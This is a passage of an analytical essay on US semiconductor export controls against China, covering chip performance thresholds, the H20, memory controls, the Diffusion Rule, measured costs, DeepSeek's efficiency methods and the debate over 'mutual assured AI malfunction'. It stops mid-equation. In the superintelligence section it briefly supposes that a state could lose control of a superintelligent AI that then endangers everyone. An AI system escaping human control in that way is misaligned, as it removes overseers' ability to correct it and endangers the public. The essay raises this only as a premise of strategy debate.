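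The three countries' controls still did not match. Japan and the Netherlands controlled only listed equipment and did not copy the American ban on supplying ordinary goods to advanced factories or the US-person rule, which restricted what American citizens could do. A Japanese company could still sell such a factory unlisted tools and send engineers to maintain them. In October 2023, BIS relaxed the US-person rule for people working for companies from allied countries, which removed one source of friction with ASML.

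### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

After a year BIS concluded that chips outside its controls could train AI models nearly as well as those it had restricted. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, it dropped the interconnect condition, so slowing the connection between chips no longer made them legal. It also rewrote the speed formula and named the result total processing performance (TPP):

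TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so their published speeds already include the doubling.

With a limit on speed alone, a manufacturer could have sold China many small chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot dilute the density by adding cheap, old-fashioned silicon. For data-centre chips, the rule set two levels of control:

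- A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- The exporter must notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection if the TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and the density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if the TPP is at least 1,600 and the density between 3.2 and 5.92.

For example, Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes half the numbers are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. BIS counts the speed without skipping, which is 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut it into seven equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 2,260 and the same density, and would still need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut it into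 ten to get each chip's TPP below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2022 chip thresholds | Sale to China under the 2023 chip thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
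| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

A year after the October 2022 rules, BIS was still basing its limits on the A100, a chip from 2020. The upper density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.0, and the speed limit of 4,800 is just below its 4,992.

BIS had found reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the new rule also required a licence to sell chips to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The rule extended the licence requirement to other countries through which chips might reach China, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, though BIS would usually approve sales to those countries. BIS also asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules for rented compute.

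Companies and members of the public had sent BIS their objections to the 2022 rule. One commenter doubted that the United States could keep the largest possible lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. Another warned that China might retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. BIS replied that it took such concerns into account but they could not deter it from protecting national security. It also responded to a complaint that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers, saying that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. This reasoning supports denying China those items only until China learns to make them.

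### Why the H20 was legal and still useful

Nvidia had a new chip for China, the H20, within weeks. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, it performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the first notification test begins. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the chip's density at 2.9, also just below the 3.2 at which the second test begins.

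Nvidia reached the low density by taking a full-sized H100 chip and leaving most of its arithmetic power unused. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but needs as much advanced silicon. Legal computing power therefore cost more to make, because each unit took several times more silicon.

But the rule did not limit memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Because BIS had dropped the interconnect condition, Nvidia could also restore the full connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second between chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that the H20 would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100.

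A chip with a slower processor can generate text faster if it reads memory faster. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest designs the chip must read every parameter from memory for each token and perform about two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic, while the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds and about half a millisecond. Reading memory takes nearly all the time on both chips, so the H20 can write about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48.

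This advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once. The chip can use each parameter it reads to compute every user's next token, so more users mean more arithmetic for the same amount of reading. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users, ignoring the memory each conversation takes up. A company with heavy traffic would therefore benefit less from the H20 than the 20 per cent figure suggests. City Journal still calls the H20 "formidable" for running models, a task it considers increasingly important now that models reason at length and work as agents.

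Training depends much more on arithmetic, at which the H20 is far weaker than the H100, but developers can still train models on H20s if they have enough of them. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, and argues that this very likely broke the existing controls. Under the supercomputer rule, a chip that is legal on its own could be illegal in bulk. An H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them reach 200 petaflops, and a data centre that fits them into the specified volume counts as a supercomputer. The rule is difficult to enforce because the exporter has to know how the buyer will arrange the chips after delivery.

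According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H20 was the best chip that American companies could sell to China until President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. His administration did halt H20 sales for a time in 2025.

### How a fixed threshold widens the gap

Under the sliding scale, the best chip that China could buy improved along with the best chip in the world. A fixed threshold keeps the best chip China can buy at the same level, so the gap widens faster when chips improve faster. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by about 62 per cent a year.

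If the best chip starts out G times as fast as the best legal one, then after t years the ratio is:

G × 2^(t / 1.43)

In late 2023 the H100 had 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. At the measured rate of progress, and with no change to the rule, the ratio would reach about 18 after two years and 75 after five. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the actual gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, before a proposed loosening that would cut it to 3.54. A fixed threshold therefore does what Sullivan had called for, and it becomes stricter each year without a new decision by officials. American companies also lose more potential sales each year, because a growing share of their products is above the threshold.

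This gap is between individual chips, though, not countries. A Chinese company can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, but it then needs more electricity, space and engineering. The gap also grows more slowly for running models than for training them, because running them depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. In the same study, memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, it would grow less than threefold in five years, while arithmetic speed would grow elevenfold. The threshold also limits only what China imports. Once Chinese factories can make something better than the best legal import, the gap depends on their progress, and American controls can affect it only by slowing that progress.

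### December 2024: memory and more tools

On 2 December 2024 BIS targeted those factories with new rules. Its stated aim was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI and weapons. The main new measure was a control on high-bandwidth memory.

Memory is a bottleneck because processors' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed at which memory can supply data. HBM eases the problem by connecting the memory chips in each stack with thousands of vertical wires. The fastest gaming cards of the time, which used ordinary graphics memory, could read about 1 terabyte per second. At that speed, the 70-gigabyte model in the example above would generate about 14 tokens per second, however fast the processor was. Huawei could design an AI processor and SMIC could make it, but both depended on foreign companies for the memory it needed.

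BIS measured HBM by bandwidth density, the data it can transfer per second divided by its area, and required a licence for HBM above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. All the HBM then in production exceeded this limit. Each of the H100's five stacks supplies about 670 gigabytes per second from 110 to 120 square millimetres, a density roughly three times the limit. The rule applied to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea because they use American technology.

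The control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. BIS continued to judge those packages by the processor's TPP. Nvidia could therefore go on selling China the H20, with 96 gigabytes of HBM inside, while Samsung could not sell the same memory to Huawei without a licence. Chinese companies could still get fast memory, but only as part of an American chip, which kept them dependent on Nvidia by making it harder for China to replace.

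BIS also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to its controls, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers. It extended US jurisdiction to foreign-made tools bound for some listed chipmakers if the tools contained any chip produced with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. It exempted tools exported from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The exemption gave allies a reason to keep strict controls of their own, and it spared Washington another open dispute over ASML and Tokyo Electron.

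### January 2025: licences for the whole world

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country. Its stated aims were to spread American AI abroad, keep the most powerful systems in the United States and allied countries, and stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

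The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips for use in those countries almost freely. Licence applications for China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and the Gulf states, had quotas. Each could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the quota.

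Large cloud companies could avoid the country quotas by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting security standards and limits on where they put their chips. A company based in the United States or an allied country could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developers had published the parameters for anyone to download.

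The earlier controls had tried to widen the gap by limiting what China could buy. The Diffusion Rule would also have given Washington a say over how much compute nearly every other country could have. It offered some protection against smuggling, since a country with a quota has less to spare for resale. But it gave friendly governments a reason to look for other suppliers, and Nvidia argued that it would weaken America's position.

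Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

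## 2022 to early 2025: first measurements of what the controls cost each side

### What American suppliers lost

BIS had put Chinese organisations on its lists for years before it wrote the October 2022 rules, so economists could measure what happens to American suppliers when Washington cuts off a customer. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected by hand the dates when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, one of military users and one of buyers whose legitimacy it could not verify. They then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify these organisations' American suppliers.

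They compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but not to anyone on the lists. Broad shocks such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 should have affected both groups similarly. If the two groups followed similar trends before a listing and diverged afterwards, the listing was probably the cause.

In the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than general market movements would explain. The loss in market value was $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the sample. Over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies. Banks also lent to them on worse terms. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that they did not give up their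 long-term plans.

The suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with such customers than similar companies did, and they formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further listings, or feared that a customer might resell their goods to a listed company. The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Three years later they had no more American customers than before, and buyers in Europe and allied Asian countries made up no larger a share of their customers.

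The Chinese companies on the lists recovered faster. They found new suppliers at home, so their number of suppliers hardly changed, and they seem to have bought more from their existing foreign suppliers, especially in countries allied with the United States. This suggests that an American supplier's losses can continue after the target has found substitutes, which is the unfavourable case for the country imposing the controls. But the database counts relationships and doesn't measure the quality of the goods, so a company that replaces an American chip designer with a weaker Chinese one shows no loss of suppliers even though its chips are worse.

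This work measures how adding names to lists affected suppliers in many industries, so CSIS's *Collateral Damage* was not quite right to cite it as the only prominent study to have measured what the semiconductor controls cost American chip companies. The study does not include the October 2022 thresholds, which applied to every buyer in China. The $130 billion is a one-time fall in market value that reflects all the future profits investors expected to lose, not an annual loss. The share-price data end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips.

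### Research spending

If the controls are meant to preserve a technological lead, the most damaging loss would be in research, because chip companies fund their next products from sales of current ones. Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, looked for such a loss in the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024. Schumacher grouped the companies by what their managers had told investors. Some said the 2019 Huawei listing had affected them, some said the same of the October 2022 controls, and the rest served as a comparison group. He compared their research spending in the two years before and after each event.

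After the Huawei listing, affected and unaffected companies both raised their research spending by about 30 per cent. After the 2022 controls, the affected companies raised theirs by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent. Schumacher also read the transcripts of the companies' calls with investors and found no manager who blamed the controls for a decline in innovation.

The 2022 controls affected the companies that made the best AI chips and the tools to produce them, and demand for both soared soon afterwards. CSIS itself offers this as an explanation for the rise in research spending, which the loss of customers is unlikely to have caused. The study therefore shows that the controls did not push research spending below its earlier level, but not how much these companies would have spent if they had also kept all their Chinese sales. The choice of companies may also make the result look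 better than it was, since the study would miss any that had shrunk enough to leave the index by 2024.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum. Its *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American companies lost some or all of their Chinese sales. China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied about half, or $77 billion. They spend 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research. If they lost the whole Chinese market, their research spending would fall by about $14 billion in the first year, from $56 billion.

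| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost revenue in the first year | Lost research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $77 billion | $14 billion |
| 50 per cent | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| 25 per cent | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 10 per cent | $8 billion | $1 billion |

These are estimates of what is at stake, and ITIF acknowledges that the actual controls were much narrower than a full break. The model assumes the fall in research spending, because it holds research at a fixed share of revenue. The CSIS figures show that a boom elsewhere can more than cover the loss, though they do not refute that assumption. The model also gives American companies half of the Chinese market for every type of chip, so it projects that they would lose $20 billion in memory sales, although South Korean companies lead that market. It also leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which stops foreign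 chipmakers from taking over many of the sales that American companies give up.

The model rests on the argument that a chip company needs the world market to pay for its research. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* adds that Chinese rivals gain the revenue that American firms lose, and points to the $5.5 billion that Nvidia expected to lose on the H20 in 2025. CSIS researchers, in a paper summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), objected that this kind of argument treats China's strategy as a reaction to American policy. If Washington let China buy advanced nuclear submarines, they wrote, American shipyards would profit for a while, but China would copy the submarines and build its own as fast as it could.

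The comparison is extreme, but the cost estimates do have a gap. In 2015 Beijing set a target of 70 per cent domestic supply, so American companies would probably have lost some Chinese sales even without the controls. Only the sales that they lost sooner, or in addition, because of the controls are a cost of the policy, and none of these studies separates those from the sales they would have lost anyway.

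### What Chinese buyers paid

China's costs are harder to measure, partly because companies that buy restricted chips have good reason not to publish what they paid. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that the first controls disrupted the Chinese chip industry, raised the prices of some devices and forced companies to cut jobs, but it gives no total for the damage. In 2024 vendors in Shenzhen told the New York Times about sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Buyers in such a market presumably pay more to cover the smuggler's risk and get no support from the manufacturer.

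Stockpiling let companies postpone the costs. For about a year after October 2022, Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China, and buyers that expected stricter rules could order more than they immediately needed. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, was still training leading models on H800s more than a year after BIS restricted those chips. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered them before the restriction, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. But stockpiling ties up money, and the stored chips fall further behind the best ones each year.

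After the 2023 rules, companies that obeyed the law had to use much weaker chips. The H20, which ITIF describes as comparable to the H100, is comparable in memory but not in arithmetic speed.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's engineers describe in unusual detail how they worked with the H800, a restricted chip with slow links between chips. To compensate for those links, they fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards. They also gave up a common way of splitting a model across chips during training, because the links were too slow for it. Up to 20 of the processing units on each chip were used to move data instead of calculating, although some of that work would have been necessary on an H100 as well.

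DeepSeek's cluster was also limited in size. The company designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but installed only a little over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". The controls had taken up engineering time and reduced the scale of the cluster, but they had not stopped DeepSeek from training its model.

Some Chinese executives said the pressure was easing. On 17 February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had reduced his worries about the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Xi's government was paying for much of the effort, so Ren had reason to sound confident.

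### What DeepSeek reported

Until the end of 2024, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, conventional wisdom held that American companies had a decisive advantage in language models, partly because they could afford enormous amounts of computing. DeepSeek upset that belief with two models. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model that it rated about equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading companies, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

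DeepSeek reported the cost of training V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and later added the cost of training R1 to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and R1 on 512 H800s in less than two weeks of running time. It calculated both costs by multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
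|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes V3 as a GPT-4-level model and its reported $5.6 million cost as a challenge to assumptions about what advanced AI requires. But DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or trial runs to test designs and data. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying a cluster, and the cost of the R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from in its final training.

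The $294,000 figure for R1 covers even less of the development cost, because DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and had first tried the method on a smaller model using A100s. Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder. The reported figures are useful for comparing final training runs but misleading when compared with an American company's whole AI budget.

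### How DeepSeek saved computing power

Most of the saving came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, many of them in separate groups called experts. For each token, a small routing component chooses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, and one further expert is always used, so only 37 billion parameters are active. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

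DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, where developers commonly used 16 bits. In theory this doubles the speed, and each number takes half the memory. But 8 bits can represent only a limited range of values, so engineers scale numbers in groups to fit. One unusually large number then makes all the others in its group less precise. DeepSeek used small groups, so each large number affected fewer others. In trials, the error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in 16-bit training.

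A different method reduced the memory the model needs when in use. To avoid repeating calculations, a language model stores some data about every earlier token in a conversation, and in long conversations this data can fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress the data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek had to work around the slow links between chips. It spread the model's experts over many chips, so the data for each token had to travel to the right ones and back. Without special measures, this would have taken about as long as the calculations. The engineers arranged the work so that the data for one batch travelled while the chips were calculating another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slower network between servers.

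R1's training method mainly saved human labour. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers without showing the model how to reach them. R1-Zero's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. R1 also needed some worked examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable. Making both models took about a twentieth of the computing time used for V3.

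### Whether scarcity helped China

Some observers concluded that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be accelerating China's progress, because Chinese engineers were finding ways to use limited computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's work is good evidence for this, since its engineers designed their communication methods to work around the H800's slow connections between chips.

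The other methods are weaker evidence of the controls' effect. Google researchers, who were not short of chips, had published a large model built from experts by 2021. DeepSeek had already used experts and compressed memory in its previous model, and as a start-up with far less money than Google, it would have wanted to save computing power whatever BIS did. Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have developed without the controls. It might have been less frugal, but it would have had more chips.

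Others denied that DeepSeek had tested the controls. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argued that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. ChinaTalk's later essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that errors in the 2022 thresholds let Nvidia sell the H800, which made DeepSeek's rise possible. The technical details support these arguments. BIS had limited the speed of the H800's links between chips but not its speed at AI arithmetic, which DeepSeek's 8-bit training fully used. V3 is evidence that a skilled team can work around slow links between chips, but not that it could have done as well with H20s.

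Efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. Suppose a new method reduces the computing needed for a given result to a tenth. A laboratory with 2,000 chips can then do what used to take 20,000, and one with 100,000 chips can do what used to take a million. The larger laboratory can still do 50 times as much, and the absolute gap between them has grown tenfold. American developers could adopt DeepSeek's methods too, because the company published them.

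Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated that the network between their servers limited V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 newer chips with much faster links and which Chinese companies could not legally buy, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical limits that count only communication time, and real systems are slower. Speed matters more for reasoning models, because they write long chains of working before they answer and produce huge numbers of trial answers during training.

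However, the argument that efficiency favours the side with more chips is about keeping a relative lead, which is a different aim from denying a rival a capability. If a model is good enough to help design a weapon, someone else having a better one makes little difference to the victim. As methods improve, a given number of chips can train models that once needed many more, so an unchanged limit on chips denies the rival less each year, even if the American lead does not shrink.

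Later evidence partly supported each side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That counts against the belief that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese models far behind, although it does not show that the shortage made them better. In September 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions, which strengthened the case that the stricter controls had not yet been tested. CSIS still projected that the United States would end 2025 with about three times as many AI accelerators as China, so the gap in models had narrowed much more than the gap in compute.

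## From March 2025: the dispute over whether a large American lead is stable

After March 2025, debate grew over what would happen if the controls kept the United States far ahead. The argument over DeepSeek was about whether they could. A country that expects a rival to overpower it may act first, so a wide capability gap could make conflict more likely. Some think a narrow gap is worse, because two close rivals have no time to be careful. Most of the debate rests on theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

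### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that one state's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would threaten other states. The state might use the AI to develop weapons that nobody could resist, or it might lose control of the AI, which could then endanger everyone. They therefore expected other states to try to disable the project before it succeeded.

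The three called this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so in theory no state tries. The sabotage could begin with covert tampering that spoils a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.

The threat depends more on the gap between countries than on how good any one country's AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A recursion could turn an initial lead of a few months into an enormous lead in capability, and they consider it the clearest case for sabotage.

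### What chip controls do to this kind of deterrence

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the strategy's other two parts as nonproliferation and competitiveness. Chip controls belong mainly to nonproliferation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. For competitiveness, they urged the United States to make more AI chips at home because it relied on Taiwan for them.

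Neither recommendation requires the largest possible lead over China, which Jake Sullivan had set as the American goal in 2022. If MAIM works as described, such a lead would provoke an attack. The proposal's supporters have sometimes combined the aims of maintaining strategic advantage and preventing escalation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM as a way to do both.

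Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain among the weaknesses that let one state obstruct another's AI projects for months or years. By that reasoning, export controls are already a mild and legal form of maiming. But the American controls applied whether or not Chinese laboratories attempted anything dangerous. They could therefore slow a Chinese recursion, but they gave Beijing no reason to refrain from one.

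Controls might also weaken deterrence by leaving China with few data centres worth attacking. China would then have less reason to fear that the United States would respond in kind if it sabotaged an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja raise a similar worry about Russia, that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China was far from that position in 2025. It had millions of AI accelerators, and any exchange of attacks would also put its trade and cities at risk.

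How chip controls affect China's ability to strike back depends on the method. China does not need advanced chips to launch missiles or bribe technicians. It may come to need them for cyberattacks, if the best attacks and defences both depend on large amounts of compute. The side with more compute could then break into its rival's data centres while protecting its own, so the vulnerability would no longer be mutual.

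Export controls could support deterrence by making compute easier to count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each government-controlled dual-use nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording each change of owner, with random audits. Under his proposal, only countries that accepted international inspection of their AI projects could import the chips.

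Belfield's scheme offers chips as a reward for openness. The controls of 2022 to 2024 offered China nothing in return for opening its data centres. They also gave buyers a reason to hide their chips and Beijing a reason to make its own, which made Chinese compute harder for Washington to count. Even an exact count would not show whether the chips were being used for a military or a civilian project, and a low count would not rule out a leading model, since DeepSeek had trained one on about 2,000 chips.

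### The critics and the replies

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, was an early reply. Mazarr restates their main objections in his later essay. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other with growing suspicion, in what the RAND researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

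In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They listed seven conditions that had made nuclear deterrence work and judged that MAIM clearly lacked four: an unmistakable act to respond to, a clear view of that act, certainty about who committed it, and a shared understanding of the rules. They were unsure about the other three, including whether an attack on an AI project would succeed. They also doubted that China would dare to attack such a project, because the United States had said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

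Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which relies on threats to punish an attack after it happens. MAIM relies on threats to stop a project before it finishes. They argue that it therefore does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

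That answer addresses attribution but strengthens another of Mazarr's objections. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM makes striking first the normal response. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is specific enough to serve as a threshold, and that a threat can work without an exact limit. They note that no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never specified which attack would bring a nuclear response. David Abecassis, another critic, had objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, it would take months to years, long enough for a rival to act.

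MAIM depends on a rival noticing another country's progress, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing it reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the American surprise at DeepSeek and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 as examples of great powers misjudging a rival. DeepSeek is the more awkward example for MAIM because it surprised people even though it had published its methods, and a secret project would be harder to follow.

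The RAND researchers also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A government that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, just as it would if the sabotage worked. If the programme has even a one-in-five chance of surviving, the government may as well continue, unless an attack would do it further harm. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the response. But they add that MAIM would be useful even if one did, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. This fallback argument claims that MAIM would impose costs on a rival, which is more modest than claiming it would prevent superintelligence.

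The two camps draw opposite conclusions about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend them, so that nobody is tempted to attack. He would combine this with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, and with enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

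*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that hardening AI projects against cyberattack and other sabotage would leave only the threat of missiles, and that this would be dangerously unstable. How much this matters depends on how frightened the weaker side is. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country gains control of the other. If he is right, few governments would want to attack a hardened data centre. But if AI systems that improve AI could give one country an overwhelming lead within months, the other would still have a motive to attack, and hardening would have removed its less violent options.

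### When a declining power fights

The theory behind these fears predates the AI debate. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided by agreement. One of his answers was a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) developed the idea and showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

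A simple version has two periods. Two states dispute something worth V1 now and V2 later. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1, but later only with the lower probability p2. A war costs it c and settles the dispute permanently. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can hand over today is all of V1. In the second period, suppose that each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning. The declining state does better by fighting now if:

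p1 × (V1 + V2) − c > V1 + p2 × V2

Rearranging gives:

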